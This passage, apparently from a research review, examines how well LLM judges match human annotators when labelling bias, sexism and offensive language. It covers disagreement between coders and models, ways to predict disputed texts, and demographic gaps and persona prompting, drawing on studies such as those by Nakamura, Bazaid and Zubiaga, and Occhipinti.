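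Thirteen LLMs, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled the texts under the same instructions as three human coders. The coders were the authors, PhD students trained in political science. They avoided discussing difficult cases because the models would not have had access to any understanding the coders reached among themselves. Agreement among the coders ranged from an alpha of 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02, slightly worse than chance, on emotive language in parliament. The table separates the seven tasks on which the coders agreed more from the seven on which they agreed less.

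| | Higher-agreement tasks | Lower-agreement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and the coders (all models except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Model matches one coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Model matches one coder when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Two models disagree when all coders agree (approximate) | 7.5% | 8.5% |
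| Two models disagree when the coders split (approximate) | 25% | 24% |

Models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, and both kinds of agreement were low on the same tasks. Within each group of tasks, models disagreed with one another roughly three times as often on texts the coders disagreed on as on texts they agreed on.

To compare clear and ambiguous texts, Nakamura and colleagues set one coder aside for each text, checked whether the other two agreed, and compared each model's answer with that of the coder they had set aside. If the coders had simply made random errors on one text in ten, one coder's error would not help predict another's answer, and models would match the set-aside coder equally often whether or not the other two agreed. Instead, the match rate fell from 89% when the other two agreed to 66% when they disagreed, which means that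 some texts are hard for both people and models.

When two coders disagree, the third has to side with one of them, so 66% is also the rate at which models matched a two-to-one majority. That rate implies that models matched unanimous coders roughly 93% of the time on the first seven tasks and 90% on the other seven. But unanimous texts were much more common, at 1,005 of the 1,400, so by the same arithmetic they produced somewhat more than a third of an average model's conflicts with the majority label. That average includes weak models, and a fourth person would also sometimes contradict the other three, but ambiguity still can't account for all of the conflicts.

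Comparing the models with the coders' majority vote instead of with individual coders raised the models' alpha by about 0.08, as the calculations in the previous section would predict. Comparing the models' majority vote with individual coders raised it by 0.07.

They also recruited 165 American crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one task. Half of the texts were those the models had agreed on most, and half were those they had agreed on least. Pairs of workers disagreed about 24% of the time on the first kind and 38% on the second, so disagreement between models helped to find texts that divide people. The workers agreed less with the three coders than the models did, with an average alpha of 0.20 against 0.33, and the models agreed more with the coders on 11 of the 14 tasks.

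### Hard texts and ambiguous texts

A text can divide people because it has two reasonable readings, or because it has one correct reading that is easy to miss. For example, half of readers might miss a coded insult, and models might miss it too. The pattern of labels would then look the same as for an ambiguous text, even though only one label would be correct.

Specialists offer a partial test, since they should agree on texts that are merely hard. Nakamura and colleagues recruited two specialists for the climate question and three for a question about fiscal policy in World Bank loans, and had them label the same 20 texts per task as the crowd workers. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that had united the models and 60% on texts that had divided them, the same rates as the authors. Expertise evidently did not settle the disputed texts, although five people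 and 20 disputed texts are not much evidence. The crowd workers matched the specialists more often there than the models did (66% against 56%), so the models' overall lead over the crowd looks less secure.

One climate text suggests why expertise didn't help. The speaker said environmental damage threatened the existence of the Maldives. Under the instructions, a text counts if it describes climate change in terms of security, conflict or instability. The instructions list threats to a country's existence as a borderline case but don't specify which label to choose. A specialist in climate security is no more able than anyone else to tell which label is intended.

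Better instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote them for a task about Cold War crises, in which coders decided whether American officials were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the coders, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the coders reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

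The coders' improvement probably overstates the effect of the revised instructions. They wrote the revision and then labelled the same texts again, so they knew which disputes it was supposed to settle. The crowd workers had no such advantage. Ten of them labelled 20 of the texts under the old instructions, and 12 others labelled the same 20 under the new ones. The chance that two workers disagreed fell from about 42% to 29%. Their agreement with the coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which could easily be luck.

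### Errors on comments that nobody disputed

Nakamura and colleagues describe LLMs and people as "observationally equivalent" coders, but their agreement rates don't establish this. Raters with similar scores can make opposite errors, as GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT did when judging whether Arabic YouTube comments collected by Bazaid and Zubiaga were sexist. That task is much closer to judging bias than most political coding is, although people, not chatbots, wrote the comments.

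Besides GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT, Bazaid and Zubiaga tested MARBERT, another small Arabic model they had fine-tuned on their annotators' labels. The three models disagreed with the majority label on 30% to 45% of contested comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. On every contested comment, one of the three annotators also disagrees with the majority, so a model that disagrees on around a third of them is not obviously worse than an annotator.

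The published error rates also imply that nearly half of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors on the combined test set fell on unanimous comments, because there were more than twice as many of these as comments that divided the annotators. False alarms made up 71% to 86% of its errors, depending on the test set. When all three annotators considered a comment harmless, the model still labelled it sexist 18% to 23% of the time, compared with 12% to 14% for the fine-tuned models.

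Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 of the errors by content. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 89 of these comments as sexist, both with and without examples in the prompt, while both fine-tuned models got them right. Of the 89, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law, and 12 attacked one particular woman. One commenter told a "sister" that the hijab is a duty for Muslim women and not a choice. All three Egyptian annotators labelled this "not sexist", and annotators unanimously gave that label to 23 of the 35 comments on religion and modesty.

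The fine-tuned models tended to miss sexism that was implicit or contained in a longer comment. Both missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught, and all three annotators had agreed on 35 of these. Of the 73, 21 were longer comments that included a sexist generalization. In one, a pharmacist said that most psychiatric medication goes to spinsters and divorced women. Another 20 prescribed roles for women or expressed sexism in a superficially kind way. One person categorized the comments and looked only at errors, so the counts describe what the errors were about but don't show which kinds of comment the models handled worst.

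Flagging the comment about the hijab was an error by the annotators' standard. But three people are a small sample of Egyptian opinion. If 30% of Egyptians would call a comment sexist, three chosen at random would all call it "not sexist" 34% of the time (0.7³). The annotators for each dialect were two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31. A comment that looks undisputed in the dataset may be contested outside it. Bazaid and Zubiaga say they can't determine from their data whether the model is biased against religious content or applies a different reading of gender norms.

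The wording of the prompt caused some of the false alarms. In the main experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra received the annotators' definition, which covers only sexism against women. When Bazaid and Zubiaga substituted a gender-neutral definition, false alarms rose from an average of 206 to 238. Criticism of men accounted for 22 of the 115 false alarms they sorted under the neutral definition and only 1 of the 89 under the annotators' definition. Because the neutral definition covers insults to men, it would be unfair to count flagging them as the model's error.

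Some of the other errors matched a human annotator's judgment. The 245 included 19 comments that made derogatory generalizations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist", and one annotator had called 14 of them sexist.

### Why several models can reveal what one model does not

An LLM judge would be more useful if it could flag contested texts for people to review. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether GPT-5.6 Terra could do this. They averaged its estimates of the annotators' votes over three runs and treated an average near half as a prediction of disagreement. They then measured how often a contested comment ranked above a unanimous one in predicted disagreement, where chance would give 50%. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 54% to 62% across the test sets. A simple model that uses only word frequencies scored 59% to 60%, and the best fine-tuned model reached 67%.

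Nakamura and colleagues used a different signal, which was whether a model changed its label when it judged the same text again. They ran each of seven open models ten times on the same texts, with some randomness in the output. The table shows how often a model changed its label at least once.

| Model | Coders unanimous | Coders split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 31% |
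| Qwen2.5 14B | 1% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 2% |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. Even for Qwen2.5 14B, the signal has little practical use, because the model gave the same answer all ten times on 94% of the texts the coders disagreed on.

Differing thresholds can explain why comparing several LLMs predicts disagreement among people better than rerunning one LLM. Suppose texts range from 0 (harmless) to 10 (plainly biased), and each rater labels a text biased when it passes that rater's threshold. Five LLMs have thresholds of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and people's thresholds are spread over the same range. A text at 5.5 splits the LLMs three to two, and it splits people too. But if random variation between runs is small, each LLM will give the same answer every time, because the text isn't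 close enough to its threshold. The LLM with a threshold of 3 will change its answers only on texts near 3, which nearly everyone else considers harmless, so its variation would not identify the texts that divide people.

Changing the prompt should also help, because different wording can shift a model's threshold. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with 64 versions of each prompt, which included or omitted six components such as the definition and the classification rules. In six of the seven models, all but Mistral 7B, the labels varied significantly more across prompts on texts the coders disagreed on.

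However, several models can reveal a dispute only if their thresholds are spread out in roughly the same way as people's. If every LLM had a threshold between 2 and 4, all of them would call the text at 5.5 biased, and their agreement would hide the human dispute. This could well happen with sexism in Arabic. The four Arabic-focused LLMs in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study labelled 27% to 52% of unanimously harmless comments as sexist, so they mostly leaned in the same direction as GPT-5.6 Terra. Bazaid and Zubiaga did not test whether disagreement among the five models would identify contested comments.

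Weak models can also disagree because some can't follow the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues recommend removing any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, then having people review the texts on which the remaining models differ. They also use this disagreement to calculate bounds on estimates where some texts have no single correct label. Their results support reviewing the texts on which models differ first, but a higher average rate of disagreement doesn't show how many contested texts the review would miss.

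### Asking a model how people will split

Developers can also try to predict human disagreement itself. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works and classify models by whether they predict one agreed label, each annotator's label, each group's label or the whole distribution of labels. They find that research has gradually moved from agreed labels toward distributions.

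An ordinary LLM can produce a distribution of labels in two easy ways. One is to ask it what share of people would call a text hateful. The other is to ask it for the most likely label many times and count the answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers.

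They scored the predictions in two ways. Let p be the share of annotators who chose a label and q the share that the model predicted. The first score is the average distance between them:

distance = average of |p − q|

The second score is the correlation between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). These quantities are largest when opinion is evenly divided, so a high correlation means that the model predicts which texts people will dispute. The two scores can differ a lot. If 20% of people call a post hateful and the model predicts 80%, it gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority view wrong.

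Asking a model what share of people would choose a label gave a smaller distance than repeated sampling in 92.5% of comparisons and a higher correlation in 95%. This is unsurprising, because a good model will give the most likely label every time. If 60% of people would call a post hateful, it will answer "hateful" all ten times, and counting its answers would suggest that everyone agrees. Repeated sampling was better at predicting the majority label, since each sample asks the model for the most likely label.

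Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps. They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary chat models built on the same underlying models. The R1 models' reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The chat models were tested both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On 200 texts per dataset that had strongly divided people, the R1 models did better in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped, but step-by-step reasoning improved the ordinary models in 70% of comparisons.

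The averages support a narrower conclusion. The table shows the distance from the human share on the high-disagreement texts, so lower is better. The prompts included no examples. The last column shows ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on human labels.

| Task | Ordinary, no reasoning | Ordinary, step by step | Reinforcement-trained | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
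| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |

The reinforcement-trained models did worse on all five tasks than ordinary models that reasoned step by step. Compared with ordinary models that did not reason, they did better on four of the five tasks, but worse on four of the five when the prompts included examples. The harm is therefore clearest in the comparison with ordinary models that reason.

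Cautious answers also score well on the high-disagreement texts. The minority share on these texts is always between a third and a half, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.17. Every LLM average in the table is worse than that. Yet the program would be useless in practice, because it would predict as much disagreement over a harmless recipe as over an open slur. On random samples, which contain many texts that people agree about, the reinforcement-trained models had a smaller distance in 62% of comparisons. For hate speech, they were also about as good as the others at predicting which posts people would dispute, with an average correlation of 0.37 against 0.36.

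Bazaid and Zubiaga found a similar trade-off when they trained the small Arabic models on soft labels. The predictions generally moved toward the middle, which brought them closer to the annotators' vote shares on contested comments but usually further from them on unanimous ones.

Ni and colleagues looked at 40 texts on which DeepSeek-R1, a reinforcement-trained model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary one, gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the written guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them alike, while V3's reasoning considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one correct answer may plausibly have this effect. However, these models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Xu and Jurgens call the evidence on reasoning mixed, citing a 2026 study in which long reasoning mainly determined the final answer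 and did little to improve the predicted shares.

Some models have trouble even answering a question about vote shares. When Bazaid and Zubiaga asked for the three annotators' votes with 24 examples in the prompt, the Arabic-focused model Fanar gave a number above 3 for 71% of the comments. Another model, Jais-2, answered "3" almost every time. Small models fine-tuned on human labels avoid these failures and often predict disagreement better (on four of the five tasks in the table). However, they need thousands of texts with several human labels each.

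### Predicting one person's label

Some researchers train models to predict each annotator's own label, because predicting the share of people who object to a text doesn't identify who objects. This approach follows from perspectivism, the view that annotators' differing labels carry information and should be kept in data, models and evaluation.

Xu and Jurgens describe two common designs. In the first, all annotators share one model of the text, but each has a separate final layer that learns their labels. This works poorly for large crowds in which each person labels only a few texts. The second represents each annotator as a list of numbers and combines that list with the representation of the text. Annotators with similar labeling habits get similar numbers, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's.

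Most successful designs combine a person's own record with everyone else's. In its simplest form,

prediction = w × own rate + (1 − w) × everyone's rate

The weight w grows as the person labels more texts. Using other people's labels works well for typical annotators but badly for unusual ones. Suppose people in general call 30% of a certain kind of joke biased, while one annotator has called 9 out of 10 biased. With w at 0.5, the prediction for that annotator is 60%, which is far too low if their views really are that strict. For an annotator who has called 3 out of 10 biased, the prediction is 30% whatever the weight.

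Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, found that models were worse at predicting the ratings of annotators who disagreed more with others. They trained 15 algorithms to predict individual ratings in 46 English datasets, including several on hate speech and abuse, and tested them on ratings held back from training. They measured each annotator's disagreement by how often other people rated the same texts differently. Prediction error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible squared error. For a yes-or-no label, that means about 2.5 more wrong predictions per 100. The effect is modest, but it remained when they left out any one family of algorithms.

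Lowmanstone and colleagues had also expected worse predictions for people who had labelled fewer texts, but they found no significant effect. One possible reason, suggested by the weighting formula, is that extra labels matter a lot for an unusual annotator but hardly at all for a typical one, and most annotators are fairly typical. The analysis estimates a single average effect of the number of labels, so it could miss a benefit that only dissenters receive. For the same reason, it gives little support to their suggestion that people can withhold data from such systems without getting worse predictions. They acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

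None of the 15 algorithms prompts an LLM directly, because early trials were expensive and brought no improvement. Bazaid and Zubiaga did prompt one directly, giving GPT-5.6 Terra eight of an annotator's earlier labels and telling it to judge as that person would. This reduced errors in predicting individual labels for the Saudi and Egyptian annotators, compared with simply asking whether a comment was sexist. For the Moroccan annotators, errors rose from 21% to 24%. They differed most in how often they found sexism, so personal examples should have been most useful for them. Eight labels may be too few to show a person's threshold for calling a comment sexist.

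It is also unclear which unusual annotators the algorithms predict poorly. No algorithm can predict a careless annotator's random answers, but an algorithm that has enough labels from someone with a firm minority view should be able to predict that person's answers well. Lowmanstone and colleagues' disagreement score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of annotator, and telling them apart would require having the same people rate the same items again.

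## Whose judgments LLM judges match

An LLM judge may match some groups' labels more often than others', even if it cannot predict an individual annotator's label. If it matches White annotators better than Black annotators, replacing a mixed panel with it shifts the labels toward White annotators' views. Most of the evidence concerns offensive, toxic or hateful language that people wrote online, so it applies to biased chatbot outputs mainly by analogy.

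### How to measure a match with a group

Researchers can compare an LLM judge's labels with each annotator's label, or with each group's average or majority label. With either method, the judge can seem to favour one group when it favours neither. Suppose two groups have the same majority opinion about every text, and the judge always gives that opinion. If 90% of one group and 70% of the other share that opinion on each text, the judge will match individual labels from the first group more often.

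| The judge's label matches | Consistent group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| One member's label | 90% | 70% |
| The majority of three members | 97% | 78% |
| The majority of the whole group | 100% | 100% |

With one to three raters per text, the judge appears to favour the consistent group by about 20 points, and changing its answers would not help. Comparing the judge with the groups' own members shows that this preference is illusory. Two members agree 82% of the time in the consistent group and 58% in the divided one, and the judge does better than a typical member in both. The same comparison can help decide, for each group, whether a judge can replace a person.

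The groups must also have rated the same texts. If one group received more texts with open slurs, any competent judge would match it better. DICES-350 avoids this problem because every rater saw every conversation. When raters saw different texts, a regression can include a separate effect for each text. Sample size also matters, and the number of raters matters more than the number of labels because one person's labels all reflect the same habits.

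Averages can hide differences between groups. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, print a comment about abortion laws that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second point and two the third. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. The means are identical, though the women were far more divided. The study therefore compares whole distributions:

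similarity = 1 − (sum of |P − Q| over the first four points) / 4

P is the share of the judge's probability at or below a given point on the scale, and Q is the share of the group's ratings at or below it. The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when all of the judge's probability is at one end of the scale and all of the group's ratings are at the other. The men's and women's ratings in the example score 0.75 against each other.

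### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. Using three prompts per dataset, they collected 75,223 labels. They then used a regression to predict whether a model's label matched each annotator's, given the annotator's gender, race and education.

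The group effects were small, and their direction varied across datasets. Models matched white annotators more often on offensiveness and politeness, but non-white annotators more often on toxicity in NLPositionality, a dataset whose annotators volunteered online. Within a dataset, the three models generally matched the same group more often, which suggests that the texts or the annotators mattered more than the model.

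The strongest predictor by far was label entropy, a measure of how much people disagreed about a text:

label entropy = −(sum of p log p) / log n

Here p is the share of annotators who chose a label, and n is the number of labels. With two labels, entropy is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.72 if four out of five do, and 1 if they split evenly.

Much of this result is arithmetic, because when people split evenly over a yes-or-no question, a judge matches half of them whatever it answers. Entropy would therefore predict agreement even for a judge that always gave one group's answer, so its importance isn't evidence against a demographic lean. The small group effects are better evidence against one, and they hardly changed when Brown and colleagues left entropy out of the regression.

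In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) compared ratings by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 human labels from five datasets of offensive language and hate speech. Across the datasets, both models' ratings correlated better with White annotators' average ratings than with Black annotators'. No other difference between groups was consistent. The models correlated better with women in four datasets and with men in the fifth, but in a regression on exact matches they were slightly closer to men overall.

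The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Brown and colleagues report effects as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, which appear to be regression coefficients converted so that 0.5 means no difference. On that scale, Alipour and colleagues' coefficient for Black annotators, −0.118, would be 0.47. With an effect of that size, a model that matched 60% of White annotators' labels would match about 57% of comparable labels from Black annotators. Both teams found effects of about this size, but one called them negligible, while the other stressed that the gap between White and Black annotators kept recurring.

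Differences in how the studies grouped annotators may explain some of the reversals. Brown and colleagues combined all non-white annotators, so a gap for Black annotators could disappear if models matched Asian annotators well. In NLPositionality, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.66 with White annotators, 0.65 with Asian annotators and 0.41 with Black annotators. The teams also seem to have coded or counted race differently in that dataset, since White people make up 28% of the annotators in Brown and colleagues' count and 62% in Alipour and colleagues' breakdown. The reversal on race there is weak evidence until someone reconciles these figures.

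### Why the gap looks larger in averages

The correlations make the gap between White and Black annotators look much bigger than three points. These are the figures for GPT-4o mini.

| Dataset | Black share | White share | Correlation with Black average | Correlation with White average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 34% | 66% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 9% | 81% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
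| NLPositionality | 7% | 62% | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 13% | 79% | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 4% | 83% | 0.45 | 0.59 |

White annotators are the larger group in every dataset, and an average over more people is easier to match. POPQUORN, a dataset of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, has about nine ratings per comment, including roughly seven from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. Suppose any two annotators correlate at 0.3, and the judge correlates at 0.42 with each person of either race. The judge will then correlate at 0.66 with the mean of seven people, by the formula given earlier for averages. The difference between 0.42 and 0.66 reproduces nearly all of the POPQUORN gap, even though this judge favours neither group. The 0.3 is invented, and some comments had more than one Black annotator, so this shows only that unequal numbers could produce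 much of the gap. The regression on individual labels avoids this problem, so its smaller estimate is more trustworthy.

Alipour and colleagues then added three possible confounders to that regression: how much annotators disagreed about the text, how readily a person called texts offensive compared with others, and how closely the person agreed with their own group. The pseudo-R², a measure of the share of variation explained, rose from 0.015 to 0.213. The first figure already included differences between datasets, so demographics alone explained less than 1.5% of the variation. But the second regression also added the annotator's own label, which had the largest coefficient, so not all of the increase can be attributed to the three confounders.

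The gap for Black annotators widened from −0.071 to −0.118 after these controls, possibly because of how the study measured agreement within a group. It used the distance between a person's label and their group's average. If that average includes the person's own label, as the description suggests, the only Black annotator of a text agrees perfectly with their group by definition. The regression would then predict an unusually close match between the judge and that person, so an ordinary match would appear as a shortfall.

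Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, give a more general reason why studies of individuals and studies of averages reach different conclusions. When a model predicts the average label of n people,

expected squared error = model's error + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of individual quirks that demographics can't explain. For one person this second term is large enough to hide a small group difference, and for 60 people it nearly vanishes. No single demographic trait explained more than 2.6% of the variation in labels on the same text in POPQUORN, 1.7% in DICES, or 6.2% in D3CODE, which has annotators from several world regions. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

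### The same annotators, studied repeatedly

Several other studies also found models closer to White annotators, but they used POPQUORN too, so they don't independently confirm the result. Its offensiveness ratings come from 262 people, of whom 65 were not White. If Black annotators supplied labels at the same rate as everyone else, only about 34 of the 262 were Black.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) measured how far GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings were from those of individual human annotators. Their design is one of the more careful ones because it accounts for differences between texts and between individual annotators. On a five-point scale, the models' offensiveness ratings were 0.19 to 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' ratings. The gap for politeness was about 0.15 points.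 Gender made no significant difference. The distance on offensiveness also grew by about 0.01 points per year of the annotator's age, so a 40-year age difference could matter more than race. But all the demographic traits together explained little of the distance.

In the newest of these studies, Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open-weight models rate comments, emails and tweets for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters and included Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. Without demographic instructions, they matched White and college-educated annotators best. The average gap between the models' similarity to White annotators and their similarity to Black annotators was 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.089 for base models, which lack that training. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point.

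Here too, the texts had only about six ratings each, so many of the Black annotators' distributions must have consisted of one or two ratings. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the number of annotators, the gaps shrank, but the order stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models and most base models. A small gap between White and Black annotators on offensive language is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. There is no good evidence of a consistent gap between men and women.

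### Too few raters to tell

The DICES conversations are closer to the task of judging chatbots, although the ratings again cover overall safety. *Annotation alignment* compared GPT-4's ratings with those of ten groups defined by race and gender. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, Movva, Koh and Pierson shuffled the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times and recalculated each group's correlation with GPT-4. All ten actual correlations fell within the range that contained 99% of the shuffled results.

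That range was wide. For Latinx women, it ran from 0.44 to 0.64, so the test would have missed a gap of several hundredths. The study found no significant disparities between groups, but it had too few raters to rule them out. Some later papers, including the one by Schäfer and colleagues, wrongly cite it as having found them.

It did find wide variation between people in the same group. The standard deviation of individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across all raters, and within groups it ranged from 0.075 for Latinx women to 0.132 for Asian men. A rater's race and gender are therefore weak predictors of how well GPT-4 will match that person's judgments.

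### Nigerian and Indian raters

American race and gender categories may miss larger differences between countries. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) looked for the human annotators whose content moderation labels were closest to those of LLMs. In profiles based on three of its datasets, the models were consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. In profiles based on a fourth dataset, the closest groups varied by model.

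Ajayi and colleagues compared human and GPT-4o judgments of chatbot replies. Three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India labelled 1,095 short dialogues from DiaSafety as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o labelled the same dialogues under similar definitions. The study treats DiaSafety's original labels as Western. Fleiss' kappa was 0.19 among the Nigerian raters and 0.42 among the Indian raters.

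The table compares GPT-4o's judgments with the original labels and with each country's majority judgment. Balanced recall, like macro-F1, combines performance on safe and unsafe dialogues. Phi is a correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels.

| Reference | Macro-F1 | Phi | Balanced recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiaSafety labels | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Nigerian majority | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
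| Indian majority | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.73 |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude from the F1 and phi scores that GPT-4o aligns best with the Western labels, but balanced recall suggests the opposite. Balanced recall averages the share of safe dialogues that GPT-4o called safe and the share of unsafe ones it called unsafe, so it doesn't depend on how many dialogues are unsafe under each set of labels. Under the original Western labels, 46% of the dialogues are unsafe. The published scores imply roughly half for GPT-4o, three quarters for the Nigerian majority and over four fifths for the Indian majority. GPT-4o may therefore appear aligned with the Western labels mostly because it has a similar threshold for calling a dialogue unsafe.

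It is also doubtful that the original labels represent Western opinion. Classifiers labelled half of the dialogues (two of the five categories), and people checked only 200 samples. Three volunteers per country can't represent Nigeria or India either, and four of the six lived outside the country of their birth.

The contrast is greatest in "Biased Opinion", the category closest to bias, which covers replies about groups. Of its 221 dialogues, 44% are unsafe according to the original labels and 99% according to the combined Nigerian and Indian ratings, with three-to-three ties counted as unsafe. In one dialogue, a user claimed sarcastically that there are no Black people in jail because the police execute them all, and the chatbot answered, "That is a genius argument." The original label was "safe", but all six raters and GPT-4o rated the reply unsafe. The published scores for GPT-4o combine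 all five categories, so they don't show whether it usually agreed with the original labels or the raters on biased opinions.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

If a judge's default answers favour one group, a developer can try persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a member of another group, such as a 45-year-old Black woman with a college degree. If this worked, one model could imitate a varied panel.

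Early tests were discouraging. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, used about 136,000 hate speech labels from over 8,000 people. For each label, they gave Solar, a model with 10.7 billion parameters, the annotator's own characteristics and asked it to judge the same post. They then looked for what they call annotation bias, meaning a consistent difference between annotators who have some trait and those who don't, when judging hate against a particular target. It is a difference between raters and not a measure of unfairness in the text. They calculated its strength as

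intensity = (O − U) / (O + U)

where O counts the cases in which people with the trait gave the more hateful label, and U those in which they gave the less hateful one.

Human annotators differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator trait and target, while the personas did so in only 65. In the 36 combinations where both showed a difference, the correlation between human and model intensity was −0.105, so the personas did not reproduce the direction or strength of people's biases. Giorgi and colleagues got similar results from three other small models, all now old. GPT-4 did no better on DICES, where it usually repeated its default rating when told to rate as a particular group. When it did change the rating, the change did not match the group's views.

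*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) found little benefit from personas when models labelled sexism in English and Spanish tweets. With personas, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 76% to 75% in English and from 75% to 77% in Spanish, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 64% to 58% in Spanish. The paper also attributes up to 8% of the variation in human labels to demographics, but this seems to be a mistake, because its published variances reproduce that figure if it is the share from the fixed residual of a logistic model. By the same arithmetic, steady differences between annotators that demographics did not explain made up about 13% of the variation, which helps explain why a demographic profile is a poor guide to one person's labels.

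Newer models can respond strongly to a persona and still fail to match the group's actual ratings. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the overall average for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The personas apparently triggered a stereotype that these groups take offence easily.

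The models' offensiveness ratings were already too high, and the Black persona pushed them higher. This reduced their similarity to Black annotators' ratings by 0.074, more than the default gap between White and Black annotators. The models' politeness ratings had been too low, so a similar upward push improved the match. Only 5 of the 11 politeness personas moved ratings in the direction the group actually differed. Base models improved for every group, which suggests that training models to follow instructions contributes to the problem.

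Giving the model more detail about the person doesn't reliably improve agreement. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of the available traits on five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Agreement usually peaked with one to three traits and fell when the prompt included every trait. On toxicity, the best combination raised Mistral's kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. On offensiveness, most models did best with no persona.

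The peak comes partly from picking the best combination of traits. With eight traits, there are 56 ways to choose three but only one way to include all eight, and the best of 56 results will tend to beat a single result even if the traits are useless. Choosing the combination on one set of texts and testing it on another would give a fairer estimate.

Varying the prompt can also produce an improvement. Schäfer and colleagues compared demographic personas with placebos, such as a house number or zodiac sign. Some placebos changed the offensiveness ratings more than the demographic details did, though less systematically.

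The most favourable recent result comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and open models with up to 122 billion parameters. Accuracy on individual labels stayed at about 59% with personas. But when predictions were averaged over all of a text's annotators, the squared error fell from 0.191 without personas to 0.128 with personas and explicit reasoning about the group. Part of that gain may come from more varied answers rather than from knowledge of the groups. For example, if 40% of people find a post offensive and a model answers "no" for everyone, the squared error is 0.16. If irrelevant details flip a quarter of its answers to "yes", the error falls to about 0.02.

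The models did even better when asked directly what share of people would find the text offensive. Their error was 0.065 without demographic information and 0.050 with personas and reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models knew which texts a group would judge unusually harshly or leniently. Prompted models that reasoned about the group beat chance, but by less than 4 percentage points.

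## When an LLM judge can replace a human annotator

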